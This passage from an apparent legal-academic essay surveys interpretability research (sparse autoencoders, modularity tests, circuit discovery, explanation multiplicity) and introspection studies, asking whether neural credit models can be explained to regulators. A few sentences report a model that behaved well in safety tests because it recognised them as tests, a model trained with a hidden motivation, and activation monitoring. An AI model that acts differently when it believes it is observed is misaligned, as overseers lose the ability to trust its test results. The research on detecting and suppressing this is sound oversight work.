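An autoencoder's copy of a layer's activations is never perfect. For Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, autoencoders with up to 34 million latents explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in one layer's activations. In a small language model, removing the unexplained remainder, h − ĥ, severely disrupted the model's behaviour.

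The sparsity penalty can also produce latents that don't match the features. Suppose the bank's network has one direction, w₁, for any missed payment and another, w₂, at right angles to it, for the payment being on a mortgage. An applicant who missed a mortgage payment has the activations w₁ + w₂. Two latents that match these features would each equal 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. But a single latent with the direction (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and the value √2 gives the same copy with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore tends to produce a "missed payment" latent that is zero for people who missed a mortgage payment, which researchers call absorption. An auditor who checked that latent would wrongly conclude that the network had not used the missed payment.

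Chanin and colleagues found this in Google's Gemma 2, where one latent responded to words beginning with S but not to "short". A latent for "short" carried the information that the word begins with S.

Shi and colleagues list many other faults. A large autoencoder can split one feature into several. On artificial data with two clusters, a random set of a thousand latents scored better on the fitting objective than the best set of two latents. Some versions learn different latents on each training run. Korznikov and colleagues built data from known directions and found that two common designs explained up to 71 per cent of the variance while recovering fewer than one in ten of the directions. They also trained an autoencoder on a real language model with part of the autoencoder frozen at its random starting values. It scored 0.87 on a standard test of how well descriptions of the latents predict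 their activity, while a fully trained one scored 0.90.

A poor result from a sparse autoencoder is weak evidence that a network has no separable parts, since absorption occurs even when the underlying directions are perfectly separate. A list of latents with convincing descriptions is also weak evidence that the network does have such parts. A bank that already knows which concepts it is looking for may not need an autoencoder, because simple predictors trained on labelled examples have on average detected such concepts better than autoencoders have.

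### Earlier searches for modules

Other researchers looked for modules without trying to list every feature. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan et al., 2021) grouped neurons by the strength of their connections, which amounts to looking for the blocks in Simon's table. Trained networks often divided into groups more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) searched for the weights responsible for each function and found that common types of network did not reuse the same weights when the same function was needed in a different setting.

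Ablation can make a component look unimportant even though it contributes to the intact model's output, because other components may compensate when it is disabled. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled one attention layer of a language model at a time and found that a later layer often made up for part of the loss. Courts face the same problem when a decision rests on redundant grounds, since removing one ground can leave the outcome unchanged even if the decision-maker relied on it.

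Compensation, which some people sometimes cite as evidence against modularity, is at least as consistent with two separate components that can do the same job. McGrath and colleagues also found that disabling a layer usually affected only a few later layers, which suggests that the layers are fairly loosely connected.

### Three levels of modularity

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue that researchers had confused the claim that single neurons don't specialise with the claim that the network's computations aren't separable. They tested the second claim using double dissociation, a standard from neuropsychology. A double dissociation occurs when damage to one part of the brain impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a different part does the reverse.

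Their method multiplies the activations h by a matrix Q and divides the result into three blocks, one for each of two functions and one for everything else. They then set one function's block to zero, convert the result back into ordinary activations and run the rest of the network. Their three levels of modularity differ in which matrices they allow, and each level includes the one before. At the first level, Q may only sort the neurons into groups. At the second, it may rotate the whole layer. At the third, it may be any reversible linear map, within a limit on how much more it stretches some directions than others.

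A small example shows what the most permissive level adds. Suppose two units hold income x₁ and debts x₂ as

h₁ = x₁ + 0.6x₂

h₂ = 0.8x₂.

The directions for income and debts, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), meet at about 53 degrees. A rotation keeps that angle, so it can't put them on separate perpendicular axes. But the linear map x₁ = h₁ − 0.75h₂, x₂ = 1.25h₂ separates them exactly.

To measure the result, Saha and colleagues take the smaller of the two intended losses of accuracy and subtract the larger of the two unintended ones:

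index = min(intended losses) − max(unintended losses), or 0 if this is negative.

In one experiment, small networks received noisy evidence about both motion and colour, along with a signal indicating which to report. They were right about 87 per cent of the time on each, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Disabling the motion block cut accuracy on motion to 51 per cent and on colour to 84 per cent. Disabling the colour block cut accuracy on colour to 56 per cent and on motion to 85 per cent. The intended losses are about 36 and 31 percentage points and the unintended ones about 4 and 3, so the index is about 0.28. The index could hardly have been higher than 0.37, because disabling a block is unlikely to push accuracy much below the level of guessing.

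In the main experiment, researchers trained each network of 256 neurons on eleven tasks from psychology. They chose two tasks that share no computation, pointing away from a stimulus and saying which of two stimuli is stronger. They also compared two activation functions, softplus (a smooth version of the cut-off at zero) and tanh (which maps every value to between −1 and 1).

| What Q may do | Softplus, unrelated tasks | Tanh, unrelated tasks | Tanh, motion and colour |
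|---|---|---|---|
| Sort neurons into groups | 0.59 | 0.00 | about 0 |
| Rotate the layer | 0.73 | 0.37 | about 0 |
| Apply a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

In the softplus networks, 74 per cent of the neurons specialised in one of the two unrelated tasks, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh networks. The tanh networks still had separable parts for these tasks, but those parts did not correspond to separate groups of neurons. A more thorough search for the best grouping of neurons only raised the tanh networks' index from 0.00 to 0.08. An earlier team had concluded from similar evidence about neuron specialisation that tanh networks lack modular structure.

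Saha and colleagues used the motion and colour networks to test whether a flexible enough map can find modules anywhere. Random maps with the same amount of stretching gave an index of about 0.001, and maps fitted to shuffled answers gave 0.01.

The method also found almost nothing when the two tasks overlapped, such as comparing two stimuli immediately and after a delay, or comparing stimuli with and without a distraction. Even with the most favourable settings, the index reached only about 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. This makes the positive results more credible, but it also suggests that the considerations in a loan decision would be hard to separate, because they overlap constantly. A repayment ratio, for instance, depends on both income and debts.

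If the bank erases a direction that predicts where applicants were born, its network may still use the same information from elsewhere. In the motion and colour networks, a single direction accounted for 77 per cent of the variance in the strength of the motion evidence. Erasing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks did not depend on that direction alone.

### Which results rest on ablation

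Saha and colleagues also studied image models and language models. They write in their abstract that content separates from style, and syntax from meaning, under "subspace ablation", but the experiments they describe for these models are different. They found each image's nearest neighbours within the content block and within the style block, and checked what the neighbours had in common with it. They also compared correlations within each block.

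In one image model, neighbours in the style block shared the image's style about 16 times as often as neighbours in the content block did. Neighbours in the content block shared the image's content about five times as often as those in the style block. When Q could only sort neurons into groups, both ratios were close to 1, so the blocks did not separate style from content. Three language models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters showed a similar pattern for sentences with the same meaning or the same grammar. The method worked poorly on the ResNet family of image models.

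These results show that the models store the two kinds of information in separable ways. They don't show that disabling the content block would stop a model from recognising objects while leaving its judgment of texture intact. Saha and colleagues describe that test as a natural next step, so their causal evidence comes only from the networks of 256 neurons.

### Taking the parameters apart

A network's parameters determine how it computes its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed the parameters of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They included every weight matrix except those that convert words to and from activations.

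The method's basic building block, called a subcomponent, is a matrix of the form uvᵀ. It measures how much of the direction v is present in the incoming activations and adds a proportional amount of the direction u to the output. The method expresses each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents plus a small remainder. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

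The researchers require four properties of the components. The components must add up to the original parameters. As few as possible should matter for any one input. Any selection that includes the ones that matter should reproduce the model's output for that input. Each component should also be as simple as possible, since otherwise the whole network would count as one component.

The requirement about selections is the hardest to meet. For every input, a second network gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1. The researchers may multiply the subcomponent by any number from g to 1, so they can remove, halve or keep a subcomponent whose importance is 0. The output should stay nearly the same for every permitted combination of these numbers.

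Removing all the unimportant pieces at once would be an easier test, but it can mislead. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an applicant's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both look unimportant, although removing either alone would change it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that someone could pass the easier test by making up a separate component for every training example, and learn nothing about how the network works. Nobody can try every combination of removals, so the researchers test random ones and use adversarial ablation, in which an optimisation procedure looks for the combination that does the most damage.

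They gave the method room for 38,912 subcomponents, and it used about 10,000. On average, 205 of these mattered for each word or word fragment. In further runs with between half and four times as much room, the number in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000, so the method doesn't seem to split features just because it has space. Many subcomponents had recognisable roles. One responded to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and several to the first character of an emoticon. Changing one of these made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. The researchers admit they chose an easy case, and conventional retraining on 947 examples gave a better result with fewer side effects.

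The parts they found often crossed the boundaries that programmers had built into the model. Attention heads are the units that move information between positions in a text, and researchers usually study them one at a time. But one pair of subcomponents that directed attention to the preceding words worked across several heads. Treating each head as a separate part would have revealed only fragments of this pair.

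The decomposition is still rough. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. The adversarial results are more troubling. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging combinations of subcomponents to weaken, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, where 0 means no change. The difference was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, even though the search could only weaken subcomponents that the method had marked as partly or wholly unimportant.

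They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations people would realistically perform, rather than perfect robustness, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of noise from a huge number of idle pieces. They say they have no fully satisfying answer on how much robustness is enough.

They also acknowledge assuming that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input, and write that "without modularity, networks simply couldn't be decomposed into separable functional units". Their method rewards explanations that use few subcomponents, so finding such explanations is not independent proof that the network is modular. But the assumption could have failed. If the model had needed most of its 10,000 subcomponents for every word, rewarding sparsity would not have produced tolerable predictions with 205, however strong the reward.

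### What "not modular" can still mean

In many neural networks, single neurons don't specialise, so the networks are not modular in that sense. This makes little practical difference, because software can erase a direction in a network's activations as easily as a neuron. Some networks do have separable parts, since Saha and colleagues separated unrelated tasks in small networks.

Sometimes people mean that two functions share machinery. That is often true of neural networks, but also of ordinary programs. Imagine a program that converts a price into euros and then, for some customers, adds a fee. Breaking the fee step affects only those customers, but breaking the conversion also spoils the prices that include a fee. Double dissociation is therefore impossible, although programmers would call the program modular. So the low scores for overlapping tasks don't show that the networks lacked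 modules.

Some kinds of information can't be separated in any system. Saha and colleagues tried to separate the exact content of images of handwritten digits from the category of digit, and failed because whatever identifies one particular picture of a 7 also identifies it as a 7. Similarly, a bank can't remove information about an applicant's district from its network while the network still uses her full address.

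The remaining meaning is that the parts interfere with each other, so that removing one disturbs the others. Superposition makes some interference unavoidable, and the adversarial ablations show that it can be severe. Whether it matters depends on the use. A court that wants to remove one unlawful consideration needs only one ablation that leaves the other parts undisturbed, even if the decomposition fails under the worst of an enormous number of combinations of ablations.

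Premise 4 is therefore too broad. A weaker version still holds, namely that nobody has shown that large networks in actual use have separable parts for the considerations that matter in legal disputes. The strongest causal evidence comes from networks with 256 neurons, and the parameter decomposition covers a language model far smaller than the ones companies sell. Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to much larger models, but with all the faults described above.

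The effects of a network's size are hard to predict because more dimensions leave more room for both separate directions and duplicates. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that detected French text in language models of different sizes. Disabling one such neuron raised the prediction error by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion.

The choice of functions may be a bigger problem than size. Saha and colleagues got their clearest results from tasks they knew to be unrelated, and Bushnaq and colleagues picked emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to handle nothing else. A claimant has less choice about which functions to separate. If she alleges that the bank's network penalised her for being born abroad, the closest lawful consideration may be her short credit history, which is common among recent immigrants. The network might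 use a single internal feature for both, in which case erasing it would remove the lawful ground along with the unlawful one.

Size is less of an obstacle for the bank. A network that scores loan applications from a few dozen facts can be much smaller than a language model, and the bank could also buy one built from separate modules. With an ordinary network, the bank's engineers could look for a block that carries country of birth, disable it and rerun past applications. The test would succeed if scores stopped differing between otherwise similar applicants born in different countries, while the network responded to income and debts as before. None of these studies tried this on a credit model. If it worked, the court would have its answer about that network, even if nobody could trace how it reached each decision.

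## Can circuit analysis supply an explanation fit to file with a regulator?

A bank that wanted to do more than disable one block could try to trace how its network reaches decisions and file that account. The AI Act's phrase "general logic" is vague enough to allow this. The most developed form of such an account is a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. The filing is of little use to a regulator unless a second competent analyst, given the same network, would produce a compatible account.

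### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers start with one narrow behaviour and a set of prompts that produce it. A common choice for language models is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and the researchers measure how much higher it scores "Mary" than "John". They then represent the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks (small layered networks much like the bank's). An edge connects a node to any later node that takes its output as input.

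The basic test is activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as three runs of the model. The clean run uses the original prompt. The corrupted run uses a prompt altered to remove the information the model needs, for example by changing the names. In the patched run, the researchers copy one component's activation from one of these runs into the other and let the rest of the computation proceed. Suppose "Mary" scores 3 points higher than "John" in the clean run and the two score the same in the corrupted run. If copying one head's clean activation into the corrupted run raises the gap to 1.2 points, that head restores 40 per cent of the original gap.

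Researchers can also copy a corrupted activation into the clean run and measure how much of the lead disappears. The two directions can give different results, because corrupting a head may have no effect if another head backs it up, and restoring a head may not recover any of the lead if it only works together with another.

Patching every component by hand is slow, so researchers have automated it. A program called ACDC goes through the edges one by one and removes each edge if doing so changes the model's predicted probabilities by less than a threshold τ. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effect of every edge and keep the edges with the largest effects.

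Finally, the researchers test the remaining circuit by corrupting everything outside it to see whether it can still do the task, then corrupting the circuit to see whether the rest of the model fails. Many studies make the first test too easy by keeping every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections removed during the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

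### Attribution graphs

A circuit describes a behaviour across many prompts, whereas an attribution graph traces a single output. Reading the weights once for all prompts would be better, but superposition makes this difficult. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that large weights can connect features that never interact on real text, suggesting a function that doesn't exist.

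Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic set out the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict an MLP block's output from its input through a sparse set of features. Putting transcoders in place of the MLP blocks gives a simpler replacement model. For the prompt they want to explain, they also fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model, and add an error term wherever the transcoders' output differs from the original. The input to each feature t is then a sum over earlier features s:

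uₜ = Σ aₛwₛₜ + error terms + constant,

where aₛ is the activation of feature s and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t. Each product aₛwₛₜ becomes an edge of the graph, and the researchers prune the small ones.

Each step of the graph is therefore additive, but only because the researchers fixed the attention patterns, so the graph can't explain why the attention heads attended to the tokens they did. The error terms also make the output match the original model's without explaining it. Without these corrections, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in about half of cases. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), from Anthropic, reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. A bank has to explain every refusal, so it could not rely on a method with that success rate, though a credit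 model might be easier to trace than a large language model.

### Turning activations into text

Some newer methods produce sentences instead of a graph. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone, and scores them on how close the reconstruction is. This checks that the text carries information about the activation, but not that every sentence in it is true, and the descriptions sometimes mention details that were not in the prompt. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. When they trained a model to have a hidden motivation, an automated investigator found it in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the descriptions, compared with less than 3 per cent without them. Related methods include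 activation oracles, which Anthropic introduced in December 2025 to answer questions about activations, and the Jacobian lens, which lists the concepts a model represents at a given layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) have since refined the lens in *Circuits Updates*. These methods are useful for generating hypotheses, but a regulator would need separate evidence for any particular sentence.

### Many perfect explanations of one small network

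An explanation is identifiable if the available tests single it out from incompatible alternatives. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined whether explanations are identifiable in networks small enough to list the candidates. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A bank might use this rule to send an application for manual review when exactly one of two credit bureaus reports a missed payment.

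A programmer could write the rule as "at least one bureau reports it, but not both" or as "the first reports it and the second doesn't, or the other way round". These are different algorithms with the same outputs. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found both in the same network. For each one, changing the units that supposedly held an intermediate step changed the output exactly as it should if the network ran that algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, counting each algorithm once for every place in the network where it fitted.

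They also searched in the other order, looking first for circuits and then for interpretations. They found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. Even a single unit can have several interpretations. Suppose a unit computes x₁ + x₂, where each input is 1 if that bureau reports a missed payment, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. An analyst can interpret the unit as computing "either" by setting a threshold between 0 and 1, or "both" by setting it between 1 and 2.

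Those two labels conflict only slightly, since both follow from the count that the unit holds. Other explanations conflict more seriously because they put the same step in different units. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but no network had exactly one.

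Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that this conflict may not matter if people only want to predict or control the network. As with the two networks that computed 3x₁ + x₂, the bank could send applicants the same letter under any of these explanations. The conflict affects documentation meant to describe the network's internal steps.

### Groups of neurons in pre-trained models

Exhaustive searches are impossible in large models, but a researcher can test every part of a small group. The interpretability company Goodfire published an example in which a language model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When researchers removed 18 neurons they had found with an attribution graph, the model answered "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons must be removed to cause such a change and whether removing different ones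 would also work.

Yavuz tested three models with roughly 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, he picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model came to prefer "Simba", or the equivalent intermediate answer, to the correct one. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

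Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Two analysts could therefore name entirely different neurons, each supported by a successful experiment. Such pairs occurred mostly when the model only weakly preferred the correct answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for a weak preference after seeing some of the results.

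Another of his experiments shows how zeroing neurons can mislead an analyst. In a smaller model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their values were nearly the same whichever country the question was about, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular country. A bank's engineers could be misled in the same way by a unit whose output is nearly constant for all applicants. Zeroing it would disturb every score, but the unit wouldn't explain why the bank refused one applicant and not another.

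### 15,840 ways to analyse one behaviour

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured disagreement in the form that matters to a regulator. He studied how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, identifies indirect objects, and varied seven choices that an analyst has to make:

- the objective that guides the search for important edges
- the way to disable the other edges
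- the kind of corrupted prompt
- the metric for judging the circuit
- the threshold that determines its size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which selects the prompts

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale committed to his analysis plan before the main experiment. He planned 18,480 combinations of options, which he calls specifications. One of the seven search objectives crashed on the library's own standard task, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a standard statement for Annex IV of which layers the behaviour mainly depends on and how many components it involves.

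| Statement | Share of the 7,561 specifications |
|---|---|
| Early layers, many components | 41.1% |
| Late layers, few components | 28.5% |
| Late layers, moderate number | 8.7% |
| Late layers, many components | 6.5% |
| Early layers, few components | 6.3% |
| Four other statements | 9.0% |

If nᵢ specifications give statement i and N is the total, the probability that two different specifications give different statements is

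F = 1 − Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

Here F is 73.2 per cent. The two most common statements contradict each other, because one places the behaviour mainly in early layers and the other in late layers. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by Mahale's count. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of the edges that appeared in either circuit.

Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file only if its share of all defensible specifications, π*, satisfies

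π* ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the regulator's tolerance. He considered tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 per cent, and a share of 41.1 per cent fails all of them. Even the loosest tolerance is generous. If 80 per cent of specifications agree and the rest are divided among other statements, two randomly chosen analysts will still disagree about a third of the time.

Simplifying the statements did not eliminate the disagreement. The vaguest version for an affected person under Article 86 could take only two forms, yet pairs of statements still differed 39.5 per cent of the time. Holding the metric constant, the most influential of the seven choices, lowered the main disagreement rate only to 59.4 per cent.

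### How much of the disagreement is real?

Much of the 73.2 per cent comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. Among circuits with the same number of edges, the statements differed in 27.5 per cent of pairs. For random sets of edges of matching sizes, they differed in 42.3 per cent, so the circuits contain information. But between 500 and 2,000 edges, random sets agreed with each other more often than the discovered circuits did.

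But random sets that large agree only because each touches nearly every component. The most common statement, "early layers, many components", has the same problem. All 2,067 specifications with 10,000-edge circuits gave this statement, and they make up about two-thirds of its support. An analyst can easily get agreement by filing a circuit so big that it hardly distinguishes between parts of the model.

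Small circuits have the opposite weakness, low accuracy. About a third of the specifications produced circuits with only ten edges. Average accuracy on the task ranged from 51 per cent for the smallest circuits to 95 per cent for others, and a careful analyst would hesitate to file a circuit that failed half the time. Mahale also counted every combination of settings equally, whereas real analysts might mostly use a few familiar ones. The choice of metric skewed the count too, because one metric rejected 0.3 per cent of its specifications and another 78 per cent. He tested only one small, old model on one task, and has not yet reported results for a planned second model. The exact figure of 73.2 per cent is therefore weak evidence about other systems, but some disagreement remained after every adjustment he made.

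Bayat Makou and colleagues found evidence that such disagreement might be harmless. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five language models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt, and the researchers varied only how common the words were. Circuits from common and rare words had different edges, but adding the edges found only with rare words to a shared core improved performance on common words almost as much as on rare ones. In every model except the smallest, the edges that appeared in most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between the conditions without disrupting the task. They concluded that the circuits were different samples of one mechanism.

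Their tests could detect a real difference in mechanism. When they trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, the same tests found two distinct mechanisms.

Mahale answers that his circuits are not interchangeable, because they succeed on different examples. Pairs of circuits agreed on whether an example came out right about 60 per cent of the time, but he corrected this for chance with Cohen's kappa,

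κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It came to 0.015.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Among circuits that barely do the task, a low kappa shows that they fail in different ways, as expected. Two circuits that are each right 95 per cent of the time would agree on 90.5 per cent of examples by chance, so their kappa depends almost entirely on whether they make the same few mistakes. They could use the same mechanism and still fail on different prompts. Swapping activations between accurate circuits, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, would be a better test.

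The two studies are also compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly kept the method fixed and changed the inputs. In Mahale's experiment, the statements stayed almost the same when the sample of prompts changed, but differed when the method changed. A regulator has to worry about the method because the provider can choose it.

### What a standard protocol could fix

Under Mahale's protocol, the provider lists the defensible options with a citation for each, publishes the program that turns circuits into statements, and reports π* and the discarded specifications. The regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are right. But a provider who writes the list can shorten it until the remaining options agree, or add near-duplicates of a favourable setting, so the regulator or a standards body would have to write the list.

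A standards body could go further and prescribe the settings, including a minimum accuracy and a maximum size, and require tests that keep only the selected edges. It could ask for activations from other cases as a control, which would have exposed the neurons in the capital-city experiment. It could also require several extractions and keep only the edges that appear in most of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by about five points.

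These rules would make filings comparable and stop providers from choosing whichever explanation suits them, but they would not make the chosen explanation true. If two incompatible explanations pass every test, a rule that selects one is a convention, like the choice of a comparison group for a credit notice. Such a convention may be enough to document a system's general logic. But if a company relies on the circuit for its explanation, the convention is hard to reconcile with the requirement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* to explain the procedure "actually applied".

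A provider could file a narrower report, stating that disabling a particular block removed the effect of missed payments on the score and changed the effect of income by less than 1 per cent. Another analyst who repeated the experiment would get the same result, even if disabling a different block would have had the same effect. The report would support a claim about what the block can do, without presenting the block as the only mechanism.

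### Where the leading teams now work

The teams that might have developed a complete account are putting more of their effort into other work. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring a model's activations for problems that don't appear in its written reasoning, and investigating why models misbehaved in particular incidents.

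Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change in 2025. The team considers interpretability good at producing qualitative insights but "weak at being complete or precise", and chooses projects that don't need high-confidence explanations. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave an example from Anthropic, where a model had behaved perfectly in safety tests because it recognised them as tests. Researchers suppressed this recognition without needing a circuit. They subtracted the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and a prompt about talking to a real user.

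Some researchers still defend decomposition. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published by Goodfire, that neurons are after all "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable units of computation". If this is correct, analysts would have a common list of parts, but they would still have to agree on which parts mattered to a decision. Yavuz's results suggest that there can be several good answers.

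The change of direction fits poorly with the AI Act's documentation rules, which require a provider to describe a system in general before selling it. These teams now find general descriptions the least practical to produce. An authority investigating one suspicious refusal is better placed, because DeepMind's team wants to gather evidence for a specific hypothesis about a single incident, such as that the network penalised the shopkeeper for where she was born, rather than prove that a model is safe everywhere.

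## Do officials and language models report their own reasons accurately?

The law requires officials to state their reasons but not to describe the mechanism that produced the decision, and the rule against probing mental processes usually stops courts from investigating how an official actually reached it. But premise 1 of the sceptical argument is that the law requires reasons that are true of how the decider reached the decision. If people often cannot tell how they reached a decision, many human decisions would fail a strict version of that requirement, as would those of neural networks.

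### Four identical pairs of stockings

In the classic study, reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it. A similar study of 378 people, using four different nightgowns, also found a preference for the one on the right.

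In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some pairs, such as "ocean-moon", were meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. On average the pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. Some of them were probably right, since about half of those who gave the intended answer would have given it without the pairs.

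Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a choice, not by observing their own thinking. In one of their supporting studies, readers of a passage from a novel said that a description of a baby's messy crib had made the passage more moving, but readers of a version without the description were just as moved. When the researchers showed the second group the description and asked what effect it would have had, those readers also predicted that it would have made the passage more moving.

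On this theory, people report their reasons correctly when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. The officer who refused the shopkeeper over a missed payment would probably give that reason if asked. He would be much less reliable about whether her accent had made him stop reading sooner.

The experiments don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had mostly chosen situations where they expected people to make mistakes. But their own guesses about what would influence the participants were no better than the participants' explanations. And the stockings were identical, so any reason based on quality had to be false.

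### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) used a method called choice blindness. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Then they showed the chosen photograph again and asked for reasons, but on some trials they used a card trick to swap it for the rejected one. In their first study, people noticed at most 26 per cent of the swaps. In a second study, with 80 people, they noticed 27.5 per cent. One person shown the rejected photograph explained, "I like big eyes". They compared 163 explanations of swapped photographs with 228 explanations of real choices and found very few differences.

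Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that people noticed more swaps than they mentioned. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which swapped the chosen picture 328 times in all. Participants objected to 56.4 per cent of the swaps at the time. The researchers then explained the trick and asked them to pick out the affected pairs. Counting both kinds of report, participants detected 92.1 per cent of the swaps. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they had not mentioned, which suggests that they noticed these at the time rather than working them out later. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, altered people's ratings of faces instead. The 88 participants missed nearly 41 per cent of the changes, but when later asked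 to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered one in only 3 per cent of cases.

People therefore seem to know what they chose better than the first experiments suggested, but this evidence is less reassuring about their reasons. Ten participants in Grassi and colleagues' experiment never objected to a swap, yet all ten later said they had noticed the false pictures. Eight of them said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. Most had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, so they gave the answers the situation seemed to require. An official who has to write up a decision that someone else has made is in a similar position.

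### What people get right

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) studied decisions that look more like an official's. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and actual weights, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding people who used only one attribute still left averages of 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

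Earlier researchers assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. Only about 40 per cent of these participants did, so the older studies may have marked accurate self-reports as wrong. Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to an observer, who tried to state that person's weights. The observers were less accurate than the participants, which is evidence that people know something about their decisions that others can't infer from their choices.

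The results are not always this good. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, the weights inferred from parents' choices had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the parents' own ratings of importance. In 16 per cent of the choices, the weights parents stated would have led them to a different school.

Judges have more practice at giving reasons, but they also know which reasons they are allowed to give. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had US federal judges decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international tribunal, varying a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. The judges' written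 reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the irrelevant facts.

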